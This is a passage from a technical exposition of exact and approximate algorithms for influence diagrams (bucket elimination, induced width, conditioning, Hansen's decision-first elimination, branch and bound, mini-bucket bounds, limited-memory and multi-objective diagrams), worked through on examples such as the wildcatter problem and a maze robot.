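Merging duplicates does not make ordinary variable elimination faster, because the program has to create the full tables first. Hansen's algorithm, which can eliminate decisions before hidden variables, avoids creating most of the duplicates. For Arthronet, it started with 162 nodes instead of 149,695, reached the same final graph and ran more than ten times as fast.

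The difference was greater for a robot trying to reach a goal in a maze within ten moves. The robot does not know where it starts and can sense only the walls around it. At the last move there are 13¹⁰ × 4⁹ possible histories, about 36 quadrillion, and ordinary variable elimination failed to solve the problem after many hours. Hansen's algorithm took a couple of seconds and produced a graph with 71 nodes. Removing impossible observations reduced this to 58. The graph shows that the robot hardly needs a memory, because its latest observation determines its next move unless it senses a wall only to the west, which happens in two cells.

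## Time, memory and the width of the ordering

Ordinary variable elimination failed on the ten-move maze because its tables grew too large. A program can predict this growth before doing any arithmetic, since table sizes depend only on which variables share tables, the elimination order and the number of values each variable has. The induced width of the ordering summarizes most of this information in a single number.

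### From the diagram to the induced width

The calculation uses the graph introduced earlier, which links two variables if they share a table. Dechter builds the same graph from the diagram's arcs by linking the parents of each chance variable to one another, ignoring the direction of the arcs, and then linking all variables that share a utility table. Informational arcs add no links because they have no tables. They affect time and memory only by restricting the ordering.

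In the wildcatter problem, P(S | O, T) links S, O and T to one another, and U₂(O, D) links O to D. The other two tables contain one variable each, so they add no links. The graph therefore has four links, and D has no link to T or S.

To find the induced width, go through the ordering from last to first. At each variable, count the neighbours that come earlier in the ordering, then link those neighbours to one another. The largest count is the induced width.

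| Variable | Earlier neighbours | Links added | Entries in the combined table |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | T, S, D | T–D, S–D | 2 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 48 |
| D | T, S | None | 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 |
| S | T | None | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| T | None | None | 2 |

The ordering T, S, D, O has an induced width of 3. D is linked only to O at the start, so it has no earlier neighbours. Eliminating O creates $\theta_O(T,S,D)$, which is why the procedure has to add links as it eliminates variables.

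The largest combined table covers all four variables, so it is as large as the table in the original MEU formula. The wildcatter's problem is too small and too tightly connected for bucket elimination to save much.

The graph's treewidth, the smallest induced width over all orderings, is 2. It cannot be 1 because S, O and T are all linked to one another, so whichever is eliminated first has the other two as neighbours. The 18 of the 24 possible orderings that do not eliminate O first all achieve 2, but the only legal ordering eliminates O first. For example, eliminating D before O keeps the combined tables to at most 24 entries, but it is the mistake that returned 55 instead of 22.5.

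In larger graphs the ordering can matter much more. Lecture slides from UC Irvine (2024) show a six-variable Bayesian network whose induced width is 2 for the ordering A, C, B, F, D, G and 4 for A, F, D, C, B, G. The second ordering eliminates B while all four of its neighbours are still in the graph. If every variable has ten values, the largest combined table has 1,000 entries under the first ordering and 100,000 under the second.

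### Why the width limits the work

Let w be the induced width of the ordering, n the number of chance and decision variables, and k the largest number of values any of them has.

Every table in the bucket of a variable X contains X, and its other variables are neighbours of X that come earlier in the ordering. If the table came with the diagram, its variables were linked from the start. If an elimination created it, its variables were neighbours of the eliminated variable, so the procedure linked them. Since X has at most w earlier neighbours, the bucket covers at most w + 1 variables, which have at most $k^{w+1}$ combinations of values. Eliminating X leaves new tables with at most $k^w$ entries each.

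With one bucket per variable, the program works through at most

$$n\,k^{w+1}$$

combinations. For each one, it has to combine an entry from every table in the bucket. A diagram with r original tables gives rise to at most r + 2n tables in all, since each elimination creates at most one probability component and one utility component. Each table is used in only one bucket, so the number of arithmetic operations is of order $(r+2n)\,k^{w+1}$. This is of order $n\,k^{w+1}$ as long as r is not much larger than n. The second pass searches the decision buckets again at most once, so it does not change the order of the bound.

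For a fixed width, time and memory grow only in proportion to the number of variables. If a diagram with thirty two-valued variables has a legal ordering of width 3, bucket elimination considers at most 30 × 2⁴ = 480 combinations of values, rather than all 2³⁰, which is over a billion.

Memory depends on $k^w$ instead of $k^{w+1}$, because the program can compute a new table one entry at a time, keeping only a running total, and never has to store a combined table. In bucket O it goes through 48 combinations but stores 16 entries for $\theta_O$ and eight for $\lambda_O$. All the new tables together need at most $2n\,k^w$ entries, in addition to the original tables.

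The next table gives the memory for a single new table with $k^w$ entries, at eight bytes per entry.

| Induced width | Two values each | Four values each | Ten values each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 256 bytes | 8 kB | 0.8 MB |
| 10 | 8 kB | 8.4 MB | 80 GB |
| 15 | 262 kB | 8.6 GB | 8,000 TB |
| 20 | 8.4 MB | 8.8 TB | 800 million TB |

The bound can be far above the true number of combinations if the variables have different numbers of values. For the wildcatter, n is 4, w is 3 and k is 4, although only S has four values. The bound is 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 combinations, while the four buckets need 48 + 16 + 8 + 2 = 74. To check whether a diagram will fit in memory, a program should therefore count the actual entries in a dry run, as described earlier.

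### Reading the published bounds

Dechter gives the complexity of elim-meu as $O(n\exp(w^*(o)))$, where $w^*(o)$ is the induced width along the ordering o. Here "exp" means exponential growth in the width, with base k, the number of values per variable, not the constant e. With ten values per variable and a width of 5, a bucket can have a million combinations of values, whereas e⁵ is about 148.

The form $O(n\,k^{w^*})$ includes the base $k$ but omits the 1 added to the exponent. Omitting it changes the bound by a factor of $k$, which O-notation ignores if $k$ is fixed. Pralet and colleagues keep the 1 and use the number of original tables as the leading factor.

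Sources differ on whether they count the variable being eliminated, so a reader comparing them can easily be off by one. In the longer version of the bucket elimination paper, Dechter explains that the largest cluster in the matching junction tree has one more variable than the induced width. UC Irvine's *Inference for probabilistic networks* (2024) labels an induced width of 4 as the maximum cluster size, although the bucket covers five variables. With ten values per variable, that mistake would make a memory estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

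Taking the word "treewidth" literally causes a larger error. Lee, Marinescu and Dechter (2021) write in *Submodel Decomposition Bounds for Influence Diagrams* that treewidth bounds the complexity of earlier algorithms, but they mean the width of each algorithm's tree decomposition. For bucket elimination, that is the width of the legal ordering the program has chosen. The graph's treewidth can be much smaller, and there may be no legal ordering that achieves it.

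Marinescu and colleagues state more explicitly that variable elimination is exponential in time and space in the constrained induced width, by which they mean the induced width of the constrained ordering. Pralet and colleagues instead define the term as the smallest width over all legal orderings. The greedy rules described earlier may not achieve that minimum.

### How much the order of observation can cost

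Suppose a hidden two-valued variable H represents whether a machine is faulty. Twenty sensors each give a noisy two-valued reading of H, and the operator sees all the readings before deciding whether to stop the machine. The payoff depends on H and the decision D. The tables are P(H), one table P(Sᵢ | H) for each sensor, and U(H, D), with 86 entries in total.

The graph is a star, with H in the centre and 21 variables around it. Its treewidth is 1, because each outer variable has only H as a neighbour if it is eliminated before H. A legal ordering, however, must eliminate H first, while it has all 21 neighbours, because H is the only variable still hidden when the operator decides. The width is therefore 21, and the first combined table has 2²² = 4,194,304 entries. Each extra sensor doubles this number while adding only four entries to the input.

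Removing irrelevant observations does not help, since every sensor gives some information about H. Changing the order within a block does not help either, because every legal ordering starts by eliminating H. If the sensors all have identical probability tables, only the number of positive readings matters, so 21 cases would be enough. But the graph shows only which variables share a table, not what the tables contain, so the program still creates an entry for every pattern of readings.

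The links between variables set a minimum width for every legal ordering. A last-block variable forms a group with all the other last-block variables linked to it, directly or through others in the block. The width is at least the number of variables outside the group that are linked to any member, because by the time the program reaches the group's last member, the earlier eliminations have linked that member to all of those outside variables. For the wildcatter, the group is just O and the minimum is 3. For the sensors, the group is H and the minimum is 21.

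The same count shows why hidden states make long problems difficult. Suppose that at each stage a machine is in one of two states and its operator takes one of two actions. The stage's payoff and the next state both depend on the current state and action.

If the operator sees every state, the ordering follows the stages and its width is 2, however many stages there are. With fifty stages, there are 100 variables and elimination needs at most 100 × 2³ = 800 combinations, even though there are 2⁹⁹ possible histories before the last decision.

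If the operator sees only a noisy reading of each state, all the states move to the last block. They form one linked group, and every reading and action is linked to it. With ten stages, the ordering has a width of 20, compared with a treewidth of 2, and the largest combined table has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 entries. Each additional stage multiplies the table's size by four. The maze has the same structure because the robot never sees its location, but the table grows faster because the readings and moves have more than two values.

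Some evidence suggests that large gaps of this kind are common. According to UC Irvine's slides, the constrained width is in practice much larger than the unconstrained width for a related task, finding the most probable values of a few chosen variables. That task also requires summing out some variables before maximising over others. The slides give no measurements, and the gap may be larger or smaller for an influence diagram, because the diagram can alternate between sums and maximisations many times.

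### Averaging utilities separately

The width of a legal ordering is not always the true limit, because the program can avoid joining some of the tables in a bucket. In the bucket of a chance variable X, it can average each utility component on its own, as Wilson and Marinescu do:

$$\frac{\sum_X p\,(u_1+\cdots+u_m)}{\lambda_X}=\frac{\sum_X p\,u_1}{\lambda_X}+\cdots+\frac{\sum_X p\,u_m}{\lambda_X}$$

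The left side is the update used so far, which adds the utilities first and produces one table whose scope includes the variables of all m utilities. The right side produces m tables, each with the variables of only one utility and of the probability product p. The program places these tables in buckets separately, without adding them at this stage.

For example, a farmer with 20 fields decides whether to irrigate each one before knowing whether the summer will be dry. The weather X is a two-valued chance variable, and each field has a utility table that depends on X and on the decision for that field. Adding the tables before averaging over X produces a combined table over 21 variables, with 2²¹ = 2,097,152 entries. Averaging each table separately involves only 80 entries, four for each field. Each averaged table depends on only one decision, so the program can choose the best action for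 each field independently.

Pralet and colleagues analyse the general case. For m tables that each contain X and a set of other variables Sⱼ, averaging the sum costs

$$O\big(m\,k^{1+|S_1\cup\cdots\cup S_m|}\big)$$

while averaging the tables separately costs

$$O\big(m\,k^{1+\max_j|S_j|}\big)$$

The exponent depends on the number of variables in all the tables together in the first case, but only on the number in the largest table in the second.

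The technique is credited to Dechter's 2000 paper, where the program applies it during elimination. Neither the 1996 paper nor its longer version includes it. Dechter's pseudocode in both adds up all the utilities in a bucket before averaging. According to the 2000 paper's abstract, the gain comes when the probabilities are sparse, however complex the utility part is.

The condition about sparse probabilities follows from the formula, because every term contains the whole product p. In the sensor problem, p links H to all 20 sensors before any utility is included, so separate averaging saves nothing, whereas in the farmer's problem p is just P(X).

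Complex utilities can still take a lot of time and memory, because the program must add all the utilities in a decision's bucket before maximising. Suppose Y₁ to Y₂₀ are two-valued observations made before a single two-valued decision D, and each utility depends on X, D and one of the observations. Again, p is just P(X).

| Step | Utilities added first | Utilities averaged separately |
|---|---|---|
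| Sum out X | 4,194,304 combinations | 160 combinations |
| Maximise over D | 2,097,152 combinations | 2,097,152 combinations |

With separate averaging, the first step takes almost no computation, but eliminating D then requires combining all 20 tables. The total work falls by a factor of three, though it is still exponential in the number of observations. In the farmer's problem, the tables stay separate because no decision appears in more than one of them.

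An example by Marinescu and colleagues shows the effect on a smaller scale. It has three decisions and two chance variables, and its only legal ordering is D₀, C₁, D₂, C₃, D₄. D₄ appears in the utility tables u₂(D₀, C₁, D₄) and u₄(D₂, D₄). Maximising over D₄ joins these tables, which together involve four variables, although no original table has more than three. D₄ is eliminated first, so there are no averages to separate beforehand.

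Another limitation is that all the utilities have to use the same ordering. Pralet and colleagues give an example with one decision d and two hidden variables, r₁ and r₂. The probabilities are P(r₁) and P(r₂ | r₁), and the utilities are U(d), U(d, r₁) and U(d, r₂). If the program eliminates r₁ first, averaging U(d, r₁) involves all three variables, because the calculation includes P(r₂ | r₁). If it eliminates r₂ first, averaging U(d, r₂) does too, for the same reason. But no step would need more than two variables if each utility had its own order, with r₂ first for U(d, r₁) and r₁ first for U(d, r₂). Their method looks for chances to use separate orders before it starts the elimination.

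### Using more time to save memory

Bucket elimination usually runs out of memory before it runs out of time. A modern computer can work through a trillion combinations, but a table with a trillion entries takes up eight terabytes. Conditioning reduces the memory needed by splitting the problem into smaller ones and solving them one after another.

Dechter describes how to use conditioning to find the most probable explanation. The program chooses a set of variables and tries every combination of their values. For each combination, it treats the values as observed, eliminates the remaining variables, and keeps the result if it is the best so far. It can then reuse the same memory for the next combination.

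Substituting a value for a variable removes it from every table, so the graph loses that node and its links. If the program conditions on c variables and the remaining graph has an induced width of q, it makes $k^c$ runs, each taking time of order $n\,k^{q+1}$. The total time is therefore of order $n\,k^{c+q+1}$, and the memory is of order $n\,k^q$. Both figures appear in UC Irvine's slides.

Conditioning cannot give a lower time bound than the best full elimination. If the c conditioned variables move to the start of the ordering and the others stay in the same order, each remaining variable has at most q earlier neighbours among the remaining variables and c among the conditioned ones. Full elimination therefore has a width of at most c + q.

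When every operation is a maximisation, the program can condition on any variables. In an influence diagram, however, conditioning moves a variable to the outermost position in the MEU formula, so the program can condition only on variables that can come first in a legal ordering. It must also combine the results in that order. For a decision, it takes the maximum. For a chance variable, it multiplies the probability and utility components from each run and adds the products.

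The wildcatter can condition on T. One run fixes T at yes and returns 22.5, the other fixes it at no and returns 20, and the larger value is the MEU. In each run, bucket O has 24 combinations instead of 48, and $\theta_O$ has eight entries instead of 16. Conditioning on O would be wrong, because averaging the three runs would give 55, the value with perfect information.

Conditioning works particularly well for the sensors, which come first in the legal ordering. Fixing each sensor reduces the width by one, so the program needs more runs, but each run is faster and the total time stays the same.

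| Sensors fixed | Runs | Combinations per run | Entries in $\theta_H$ | Total combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,194,304 | 2,097,152 | 4,194,304 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4 | 2 | 4,194,304 |

The decision rule still has 2²⁰ entries, but at one bit each they take up only 131 kB, and the program can write them to disk as it computes them.

With 40 sensors, $\theta_H$ alone would need 17.6 terabytes without conditioning. If the program conditions on all the sensors, it needs almost no memory for its tables but must work through 2⁴² combinations, which takes about 73 minutes at a billion per second. With 60 sensors the same calculation would take 146 years, so the operator needs a different kind of solver.

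The exchange of time for memory is much worse when the graph has bottlenecks in many places. For example, a most-probable-explanation problem with two-valued variables might consist of ten parts in a chain, each with an induced width of 10. Reducing the width to 9 may require conditioning on one variable in every part. This halves the largest table but raises the time bound from $n\,2^{11}$ to $n\,2^{20}$, a factor of 512. Dechter notes that a program can reduce the extra work by reusing results between runs that share some values.

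If the program conditions on every variable, it stores no intermediate tables. Dechter describes this as evaluating the formula from left to right, exploring a tree with a branch for each value of each variable. For an influence diagram in a legal ordering, this is the decision tree that analysts used before they could solve diagrams directly. The program's memory use grows in proportion to the number of variables, but its running time grows with the number of paths. The wildcatter's tree has 48 paths, and the program can skip 24 of them because they contain an impossible test result.

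Another way to save memory is to merge consecutive buckets into what Dechter calls a super-bucket and eliminate their variables together, without recording the tables in between. UC Irvine's slides illustrate this with the same six-variable network. Before merging, the largest cluster has three variables and the tables passed between clusters have up to two. After merging, one cluster has five variables, but the only table passed on has one. If each variable has ten values, the largest cluster grows from 1,000 combinations to 100,000, while the largest stored table shrinks from 100 entries to ten.

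In an influence diagram, a program can safely merge the buckets of chance variables from the same block, because it sums out all of them. If it merges buckets across a decision, it must still carry out the sums and maximisations inside the super-bucket in their legal order.

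## Adapting the method to large diagrams and to several objectives

Conditioning and super-buckets reduce the memory needed for an exact solution, but they don't help when the calculation takes too long. In that case, the user can reorganise the exact calculation, search among the policies and discard poor ones early, or accept a bound on the MEU instead of its exact value. The user can also change the problem by limiting what the decision maker remembers or by using rough estimates. Comparing several objectives changes the algebra behind both passes.

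### Separating the sums from the maximisations

Bucket elimination removes the variables in one order for all the utility tables. Pralet and colleagues avoid this by giving each utility table its own copy of the probability tables:

$$\Big(\prod_i P_i\Big)\sum_j U_j=\sum_j\Big(U_j\prod_i P_i\Big)$$

The program then rewrites the MEU formula, working through its sums and maximisations from right to left. It moves each sum inside the separate terms, so that the sum covers only the tables that contain its variable. If one sum then directly encloses another, the program merges them, because their variables can go in any order. It also deletes a chance variable if the only remaining table that contains it is its own, since the entries add up to 1. For a maximisation, the program takes out any shared probability factors and joins the terms that contain the decision.

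For the wildcatter, the result is

$$MEU=\max_T\Big(U_1(T)+\sum_S\max_D\sum_O P(O)\,P(S\mid O,T)\,U_2(O,D)\Big)$$

The probabilities attached to U₁ have disappeared because they add up to 1. The sum over S is still 32.5 with a test and 20 without one, so the MEU is 22.5, as before. The program never divides, because it adds the cost of the test only after summing out all the probabilities. Pralet and colleagues point out that this contradicts a common belief that variable elimination needs division to solve influence diagrams.

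The rewritten expression forms a directed acyclic graph in which each node contains only sums or only maximisations. Pralet and colleagues call this a multi-operator cluster DAG. Within a node, the program can use any elimination order, and if several nodes use the same intermediate table, it computes that table once. The rewriting takes polynomial time. Pralet and colleagues prove that the graph's best width never exceeds the constrained induced width, but they report no experiments.

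Lee and colleagues later measured the gain using a structure that is equivalent for diagrams with no-forgetting. The table gives averages for four sets of test diagrams.

| Test diagrams | Variables | Width of the legal ordering | Width after decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted Bayesian networks | 84.6 | 30.2 | 21.8 |
| Random diagrams | 56.2 | 20.5 | 17.9 |
| Planning with visible states | 105.7 | 25.5 | 25.4 |
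| Planning with hidden states | 55.9 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

With two-valued variables, reducing the width from 30.2 to 21.8 would make the largest table over 300 times smaller. There was almost no gain in the planning problems, and there would be none in the problem with twenty sensors, where the width stays at 21. In one random diagram, the measured width rose from 32 to 34. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares the best possible orderings, whereas programs usually have to rely on greedy ones.

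### Eliminating decisions before hidden variables

Problems with hidden states need a different approach. Eliminating D before O returned 55 for the wildcatter because the program picked the better action separately for each oil content. Hansen makes this order valid by postponing the choice. The program stores a list of each action's payoffs, one for each oil content, and compares the lists only when the probabilities of the oil contents are available. The technique comes from value iteration, a standard method for planning problems in which a hidden state changes from stage to stage.

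The wildcatter's problem now takes these steps:

1. Eliminating D leaves two lists, (−70, 50, 200) for drilling and (0, 0, 0) for not drilling. The numbers are for dry, wet and soaking ground.
2. Eliminating S creates a list for each plan that says what to do after each pattern. If the wildcatter drills after a closed or open pattern, the first number is (0.1 + 0.3) × (−70) = −28, and the whole list is (−28, 35, 180). There are eight such plans, and the program discards four that are never the best choice, whatever the probabilities of the oil contents.
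3. Eliminating T subtracts the cost of the test from the four remaining plans and adds the two plans without a test. Two of these six are never best, so four remain.
4. Eliminating O multiplies each list by P(O), adds up the results and picks the largest.

| Plan | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test, never drill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No test, always drill | −70 | 50 | 200 | 20 |
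| Test, drill if closed or open | −38 | 25 | 170 | 22.5 |
| Test, drill if closed | −17 | 5 | 90 | 11 |

The first three columns do not depend on P(O), so the wildcatter can reuse them if those probabilities change. After the neighbour's strike, the probabilities of dry, wet and soaking ground are 0.3125, 0.375 and 0.3125. Drilling without a test is then worth 59.38, and the best plan with a test is worth 50.63. The wildcatter gets the same values as in the earlier calculation without repeating the elimination.

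In general, the program must eliminate a decision after all the variables that the decision can influence and before everything the decision maker knows when making it. It may eliminate hidden variables that the decision cannot influence after the decision. Pruning (discarding plans that are never best) uses the actual numbers, so it can exploit regularities that the graph does not show. If the twenty sensors all have the same probability table, for example, the only useful plans are to stop the machine when at least a certain number of readings are positive. There are 22 such plans, including always and never stopping. Each requires two numbers, one for a faulty machine and one for a sound machine, whereas the ordinary method starts with 4,194,304 combinations. If the sensors all differ, over a million plans can remain after pruning.

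The ten-move maze shows how large the gain can be. At the last move, value iteration needs four lists, one for each direction, with a number for each of the 23 cells. All ten stages together need 123 lists, and Hansen reports a running time of less than a second. Ordinary value iteration is enough for this maze, but the combined algorithm also handles problems in which the past matters directly. In one variant, a robot that bumps into a wall cannot move at the next stage. The lists for the last move must then cover the last two positions and the previous action, which takes 8,464 numbers instead of 92. Ordinary elimination would still need a table with more than 10¹⁷ entries.

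Hansen gives no benchmark results for the combined algorithm, and in the worst case the number of lists grows doubly exponentially with the number of stages. An elimination order is also hard to choose in advance, because a dry run on the scopes cannot show how many lists will survive. Hansen suggests monitoring the number of lists during the calculation and eliminating hidden variables when it gets too large. Once no hidden variables are left, the program continues as ordinary variable elimination.

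### Searching for the best policy

Conditioning on every variable takes little memory but visits every path in the decision tree. Branch and bound skips parts of the tree that cannot contain the best policy. It needs an upper bound on the value of each action, and can skip an action if another is already known to be worth at least as much as that bound.

Judea Pearl had suggested branch-and-bound search for influence diagrams, but good bounds were hard to compute. Yuan, Wu and Hansen (2010), in *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search*, obtain them by giving the decision maker extra information. The extra information can never lower the MEU, because the decision maker can ignore it, and it can make the diagram much easier to solve. For example, a robot that knows its position in a maze does not need its earlier sensor readings. For each decision, the program looks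 for the smallest set of variables that makes the past irrelevant, adds arcs from those variables to the decision, and removes the arcs that are no longer needed.

In the wildcatter's problem, the extra information is the oil content. Drilling with perfect information is worth 55, so the bounds are 55 for not testing and 45 for testing. The program explores the choice with the higher bound first and finds that not testing is worth 20. Since 45 is more than 20, it must also explore testing. If the test cost 40, the bound for testing would be 15, and the program could reject the test without evaluating any of the patterns.

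Yuan and colleagues tested the method on small mazes with five actions and four noisy sensors. They compared it with the junction-tree method and with a search that used no bounds, on a computer with 3 GB of memory. These are the times for the first maze.

| Stages | Junction tree | Branch and bound | Search without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015 s | 0.125 s | 0.7 s |
| 3 | 0.64 s | 1.8 s | 43 s |
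| 4 | Out of memory | 60 s | 48 min |
| 5 | Out of memory | 33 min | Over 3 hours |

The junction tree is faster as long as it fits in memory. At three stages it needs 238 MB, compared with 4.7 MB for branch and bound. But branch and bound also has to store the policy it finds, which grows sixteenfold with each stage because the four sensors have sixteen possible combinations of readings. At five stages the policy has 3.2 million nodes, and branch and bound needs 343 MB.

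Branch and bound is faster when many events are impossible, because it skips them, while the junction-tree method does not. When Yuan and colleagues made the sensors accurate, many paths had a probability of zero, and branch and bound solved six stages in 12 minutes. When they also made movements more predictable, it solved seven stages in 37 minutes. Value iteration solved Hansen's ten-stage maze, which also has accurate sensors, in under a second. The mazes and computers differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest trying value iteration first when a problem has a small hidden state and many stages.

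### Bounding the MEU with mini-buckets

If an exact answer is infeasible to compute, an upper bound may still be useful. Dechter obtains one in *An Anytime Approximation for Optimizing Policies Under Uncertainty* by dividing the tables in any bucket that is too large into groups, called mini-buckets, and eliminating the bucket's variable from each group separately. Each group may contain at most i variables, so time and memory are exponential in i rather than in the width.

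For a decision, the method relies on the inequality

$$\max_D(f+g)\le\max_D f+\max_D g$$

Maximising two tables separately is a mistake in the exact algorithm, but it is acceptable here because the result can only be too high. It also saves work. In the example with one decision and twenty observations, the decision bucket has 2,097,152 combinations. With a limit of five variables, each group contains the decision and four observations, and the five groups have 160 combinations in total.

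For a chance variable, the plain version of the method uses

$$\sum_X f\,g\le\Big(\sum_X f\Big)\Big(\sum_X g\Big)$$

This holds only if f and g are never negative. If some payoffs are negative, the program can add a constant to every payoff and subtract it from the final result.

Suppose the limit for the wildcatter is three variables. Bucket O covers four, so the program has to split it. Adding 70 to every payoff gives 0, 120 and 270 for drilling and 70 for not drilling. If P(O) and P(S | O, T) form one group and the payoffs form the other, the drilling payoffs sum to 390. Subtracting 70 gives an upper bound of 320 on the MEU, which is correct but useless because no outcome pays more than 200.

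Two refinements make the bound tighter. The first uses weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1:

$$\sum_X f\,g\le\Big(\sum_X f^{1/w_1}\Big)^{w_1}\Big(\sum_X g^{1/w_2}\Big)^{w_2}$$

As a weight approaches 0, its sum approaches a maximum. With a weight of 1 for the probabilities and 0 for the payoffs, the program uses the largest payoff, 270, instead of the sum of 390, and the bound falls to 200. The second refinement, cost-shifting, multiplies one group by a function and divides another by the same function. This does not change the exact product, but it can improve the bound.

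In this example, moving P(O) into the group with the payoffs and swapping the weights helps. That group now gives the average payoff from drilling, 0.3 × 120 + 0.2 × 270 = 90. The other group gives the highest probability of each pattern over the three oil contents, which is 0.5 for closed, 0.4 for open and 0.6 for diffuse. These sum to 1.5, so testing is worth at most 1.5 × 90 − 70 − 10 = 55, and not testing is worth at most 90 − 70 = 20.

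The value of any policy is a lower bound on the MEU. Drilling without a test is worth 20, so the MEU must lie between 20 and 55. If that range is too wide, the user can raise the limit to four variables. Nothing then needs splitting, and the result is exactly 22.5. Dechter describes the scheme as "anytime" because the user can keep raising the limit and stop when the answer is accurate enough.

Marinescu and colleagues combined mini-buckets with Pralet and colleagues' decomposition. The next table shows the upper bounds this combination gave for a maze when each group was limited to ten variables.

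| Decisions | Plain mini-buckets | Plain, with decomposition | Weighted mini-buckets | Weighted, with decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.86 | 9.21 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 2,590 | 3,420 | 8.38 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 6.3 million | 732 million | 366 | 7.60 |
| 8 | 8.3 trillion | 19,300 trillion | 12,500 | 194 |

The weights and cost-shifting account for most of the improvement. The decomposition reduces the width by only one in these mazes, and without the refinements it makes the bounds worse. Even the best bounds become too loose as the number of decisions grows. If the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, as in the mazes of Yuan and colleagues, the MEU cannot exceed 1, and every bound in the table for four or more decisions is looser than that limit. The combined method also did worse than ordinary weighted mini-buckets on random diagrams with many decisions.

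Lee and colleagues take another route. They replace each sum of utilities with its exponential, which turns it into a product, and use the inequality

$$E[U]\le\log E[e^{U}]$$

They can then apply existing bounds for a related task, finding the most probable values of a few chosen variables. However, the resulting bound can be well above the expected value. For a payoff equally likely to be 1 or 9, the expected value is 5 and the bound is 8.3. The bound also depends on the unit of measurement. In units ten times as large, the payoffs are 0.1 and 0.9 and the bound is 0.578, or 5.78 in the original units.

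The hardest of the planning problems with hidden states has 96 variables and a width of 46. The best new bound for it was 67, while two earlier methods gave 500 million and 5 billion. The reported average gaps compare each bound with the tightest upper bound found by any method, not with the true MEU, so a small gap does not guarantee an accurate answer.

A better indication comes from a set of problems about maintaining a computer network, which also have estimates of what actual plans achieve. In the smallest problem, the bound was 18% above the plan's estimated value for four stages and 37% above it for ten. In the largest problem with hidden states, the bound for ten stages was 707 and the plan's estimated value was 376. The MEU should lie between these two numbers, apart from sampling error in the lower one, but it could be closer to either.

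Mini-bucket bounds can also guide an exact search. Lee, Marinescu and Dechter (2020), in *Heuristic AND/OR Search for Solving Influence Diagrams*, tried this on four versions of the network problem with a 24 GB memory limit.

| Servers and stages | Width | No bounds | Plain mini-buckets | Weighted mini-buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 servers, 5 stages | 20 | 81 s | 60 s | 13 s |
| 10 servers, 10 stages | 20 | 180 s | 164 s | 31 s |
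| 15 servers, 5 stages | 30 | Out of memory | Out of memory | 2,062 s |
| 15 servers, 10 stages | 30 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |

In the three problems that the program solved, the weighted bounds were 2% to 8% above the true MEU. Four instances are too few for general conclusions, but they suggest that a tighter bound can save at least as much search time as it takes to compute.

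### Limiting what the decision maker remembers

Even if a program could solve a large diagram exactly, the policy might be too complicated to use. In the ten-stage machine problem with noisy readings, the operator knows ten readings and nine earlier actions by the last decision, so a full rule for that decision has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 entries, compared with two for a rule that depends only on the latest reading.

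A limited-memory influence diagram drops the no-forgetting assumption, so each decision depends only on the variables with arcs into it. A decision maker who remembers everything could still follow any policy for such a diagram, so its value is a lower bound on the MEU of the original problem. Adding information to the original problem gives an upper bound.

Forgetting makes the rules smaller but can make the best ones harder to find. Suppose a worker sets two switches, and forgets the position of the first before setting the second. The payoff is 10 if both are up, 9 if both are down and 0 otherwise. The program cannot solve the second decision first, because the best position depends on the rule for the first switch. Improving one rule at a time can also miss the best pair. If both rules are "down", changing either one alone reduces the payoff from 9 to 0, even though "up" for both would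 be better. With no-forgetting, the worker would match the second switch to the first, and ordinary elimination would find the payoff of 10.

The program may therefore have to choose several rules together. If the machine's operator uses only the latest reading, each stage has four possible rules, so ten stages have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies. Each policy is easy to evaluate, but fifty stages would have about 10³⁰ of them.

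Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon prove in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams* that this difficulty is general. The problem is NP-hard even if the graph is singly connected (with at most one path between any two nodes) and each variable has only a few values. A limited-memory diagram can therefore be hard to solve despite a low treewidth, whereas with no-forgetting a legal ordering of low width is enough to make the problem easy. They also show that if the treewidth and the number of values are both bounded, an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time. Their exact algorithm solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible policies.

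Some limited-memory diagrams allow the program to optimise certain decisions separately. Lee and colleagues look for the smallest groups of decisions that the program has to optimise together. In one of their examples, the best rule for the third decision depends on the second, which the decision maker has forgotten, so these two form a group. The program can solve that group before it solves the first decision. Their bounding method also works for these diagrams. On six of them it gave upper bounds between 25 and 1,250, while an earlier theoretical formula gave values between 438,000 and 168 billion.

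### Several objectives

So far, every outcome has had a single utility. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson's 2012 paper on several objectives instead gives each outcome a vector with one value per objective, such as payoff and environmental damage. One vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Two vectors may each be better on a different objective, so the MEU becomes a set of undominated vectors.

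In their version of the wildcatter's problem, testing causes 10 units of damage. Drilling causes 18 if the ground is dry, 12 if it is wet and 8 if it is soaking. Four of the ten plans are undominated.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, drill if closed or open | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| No test, always drill | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, drill if closed | 11 | 12.78 |
| No test, never drill | 0 | 0 |

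To find this set by elimination, the program has to add and compare whole sets of vectors. The sum of two sets contains every sum of a vector from one and a vector from the other, and maximising means combining the sets for all the actions and removing dominated vectors. The question is whether the algebra behind the two passes still holds. For probabilities p and q and utilities u, v and w, it relies on these laws:

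- p(u + v) = pu + pv
- (p + q)u = pu + qu
- max(u + w, v + w) = max(u, v) + w
- max(pu, pv) = p max(u, v)

The first two let the program move other tables outside a sum over a chance variable. The last two let it maximise over a decision without including the other buckets, and read the best action from the utilities in one bucket.

The second law fails for sets. Let u be the set {(1,0), (0,1)}, where higher numbers are better for both objectives, and let p and q both be 0.5. Then (p + q)u is u, but pu + qu also contains (0.5, 0.5), the sum of half of each vector. This vector is undominated, so removing dominated vectors does not restore the equality.

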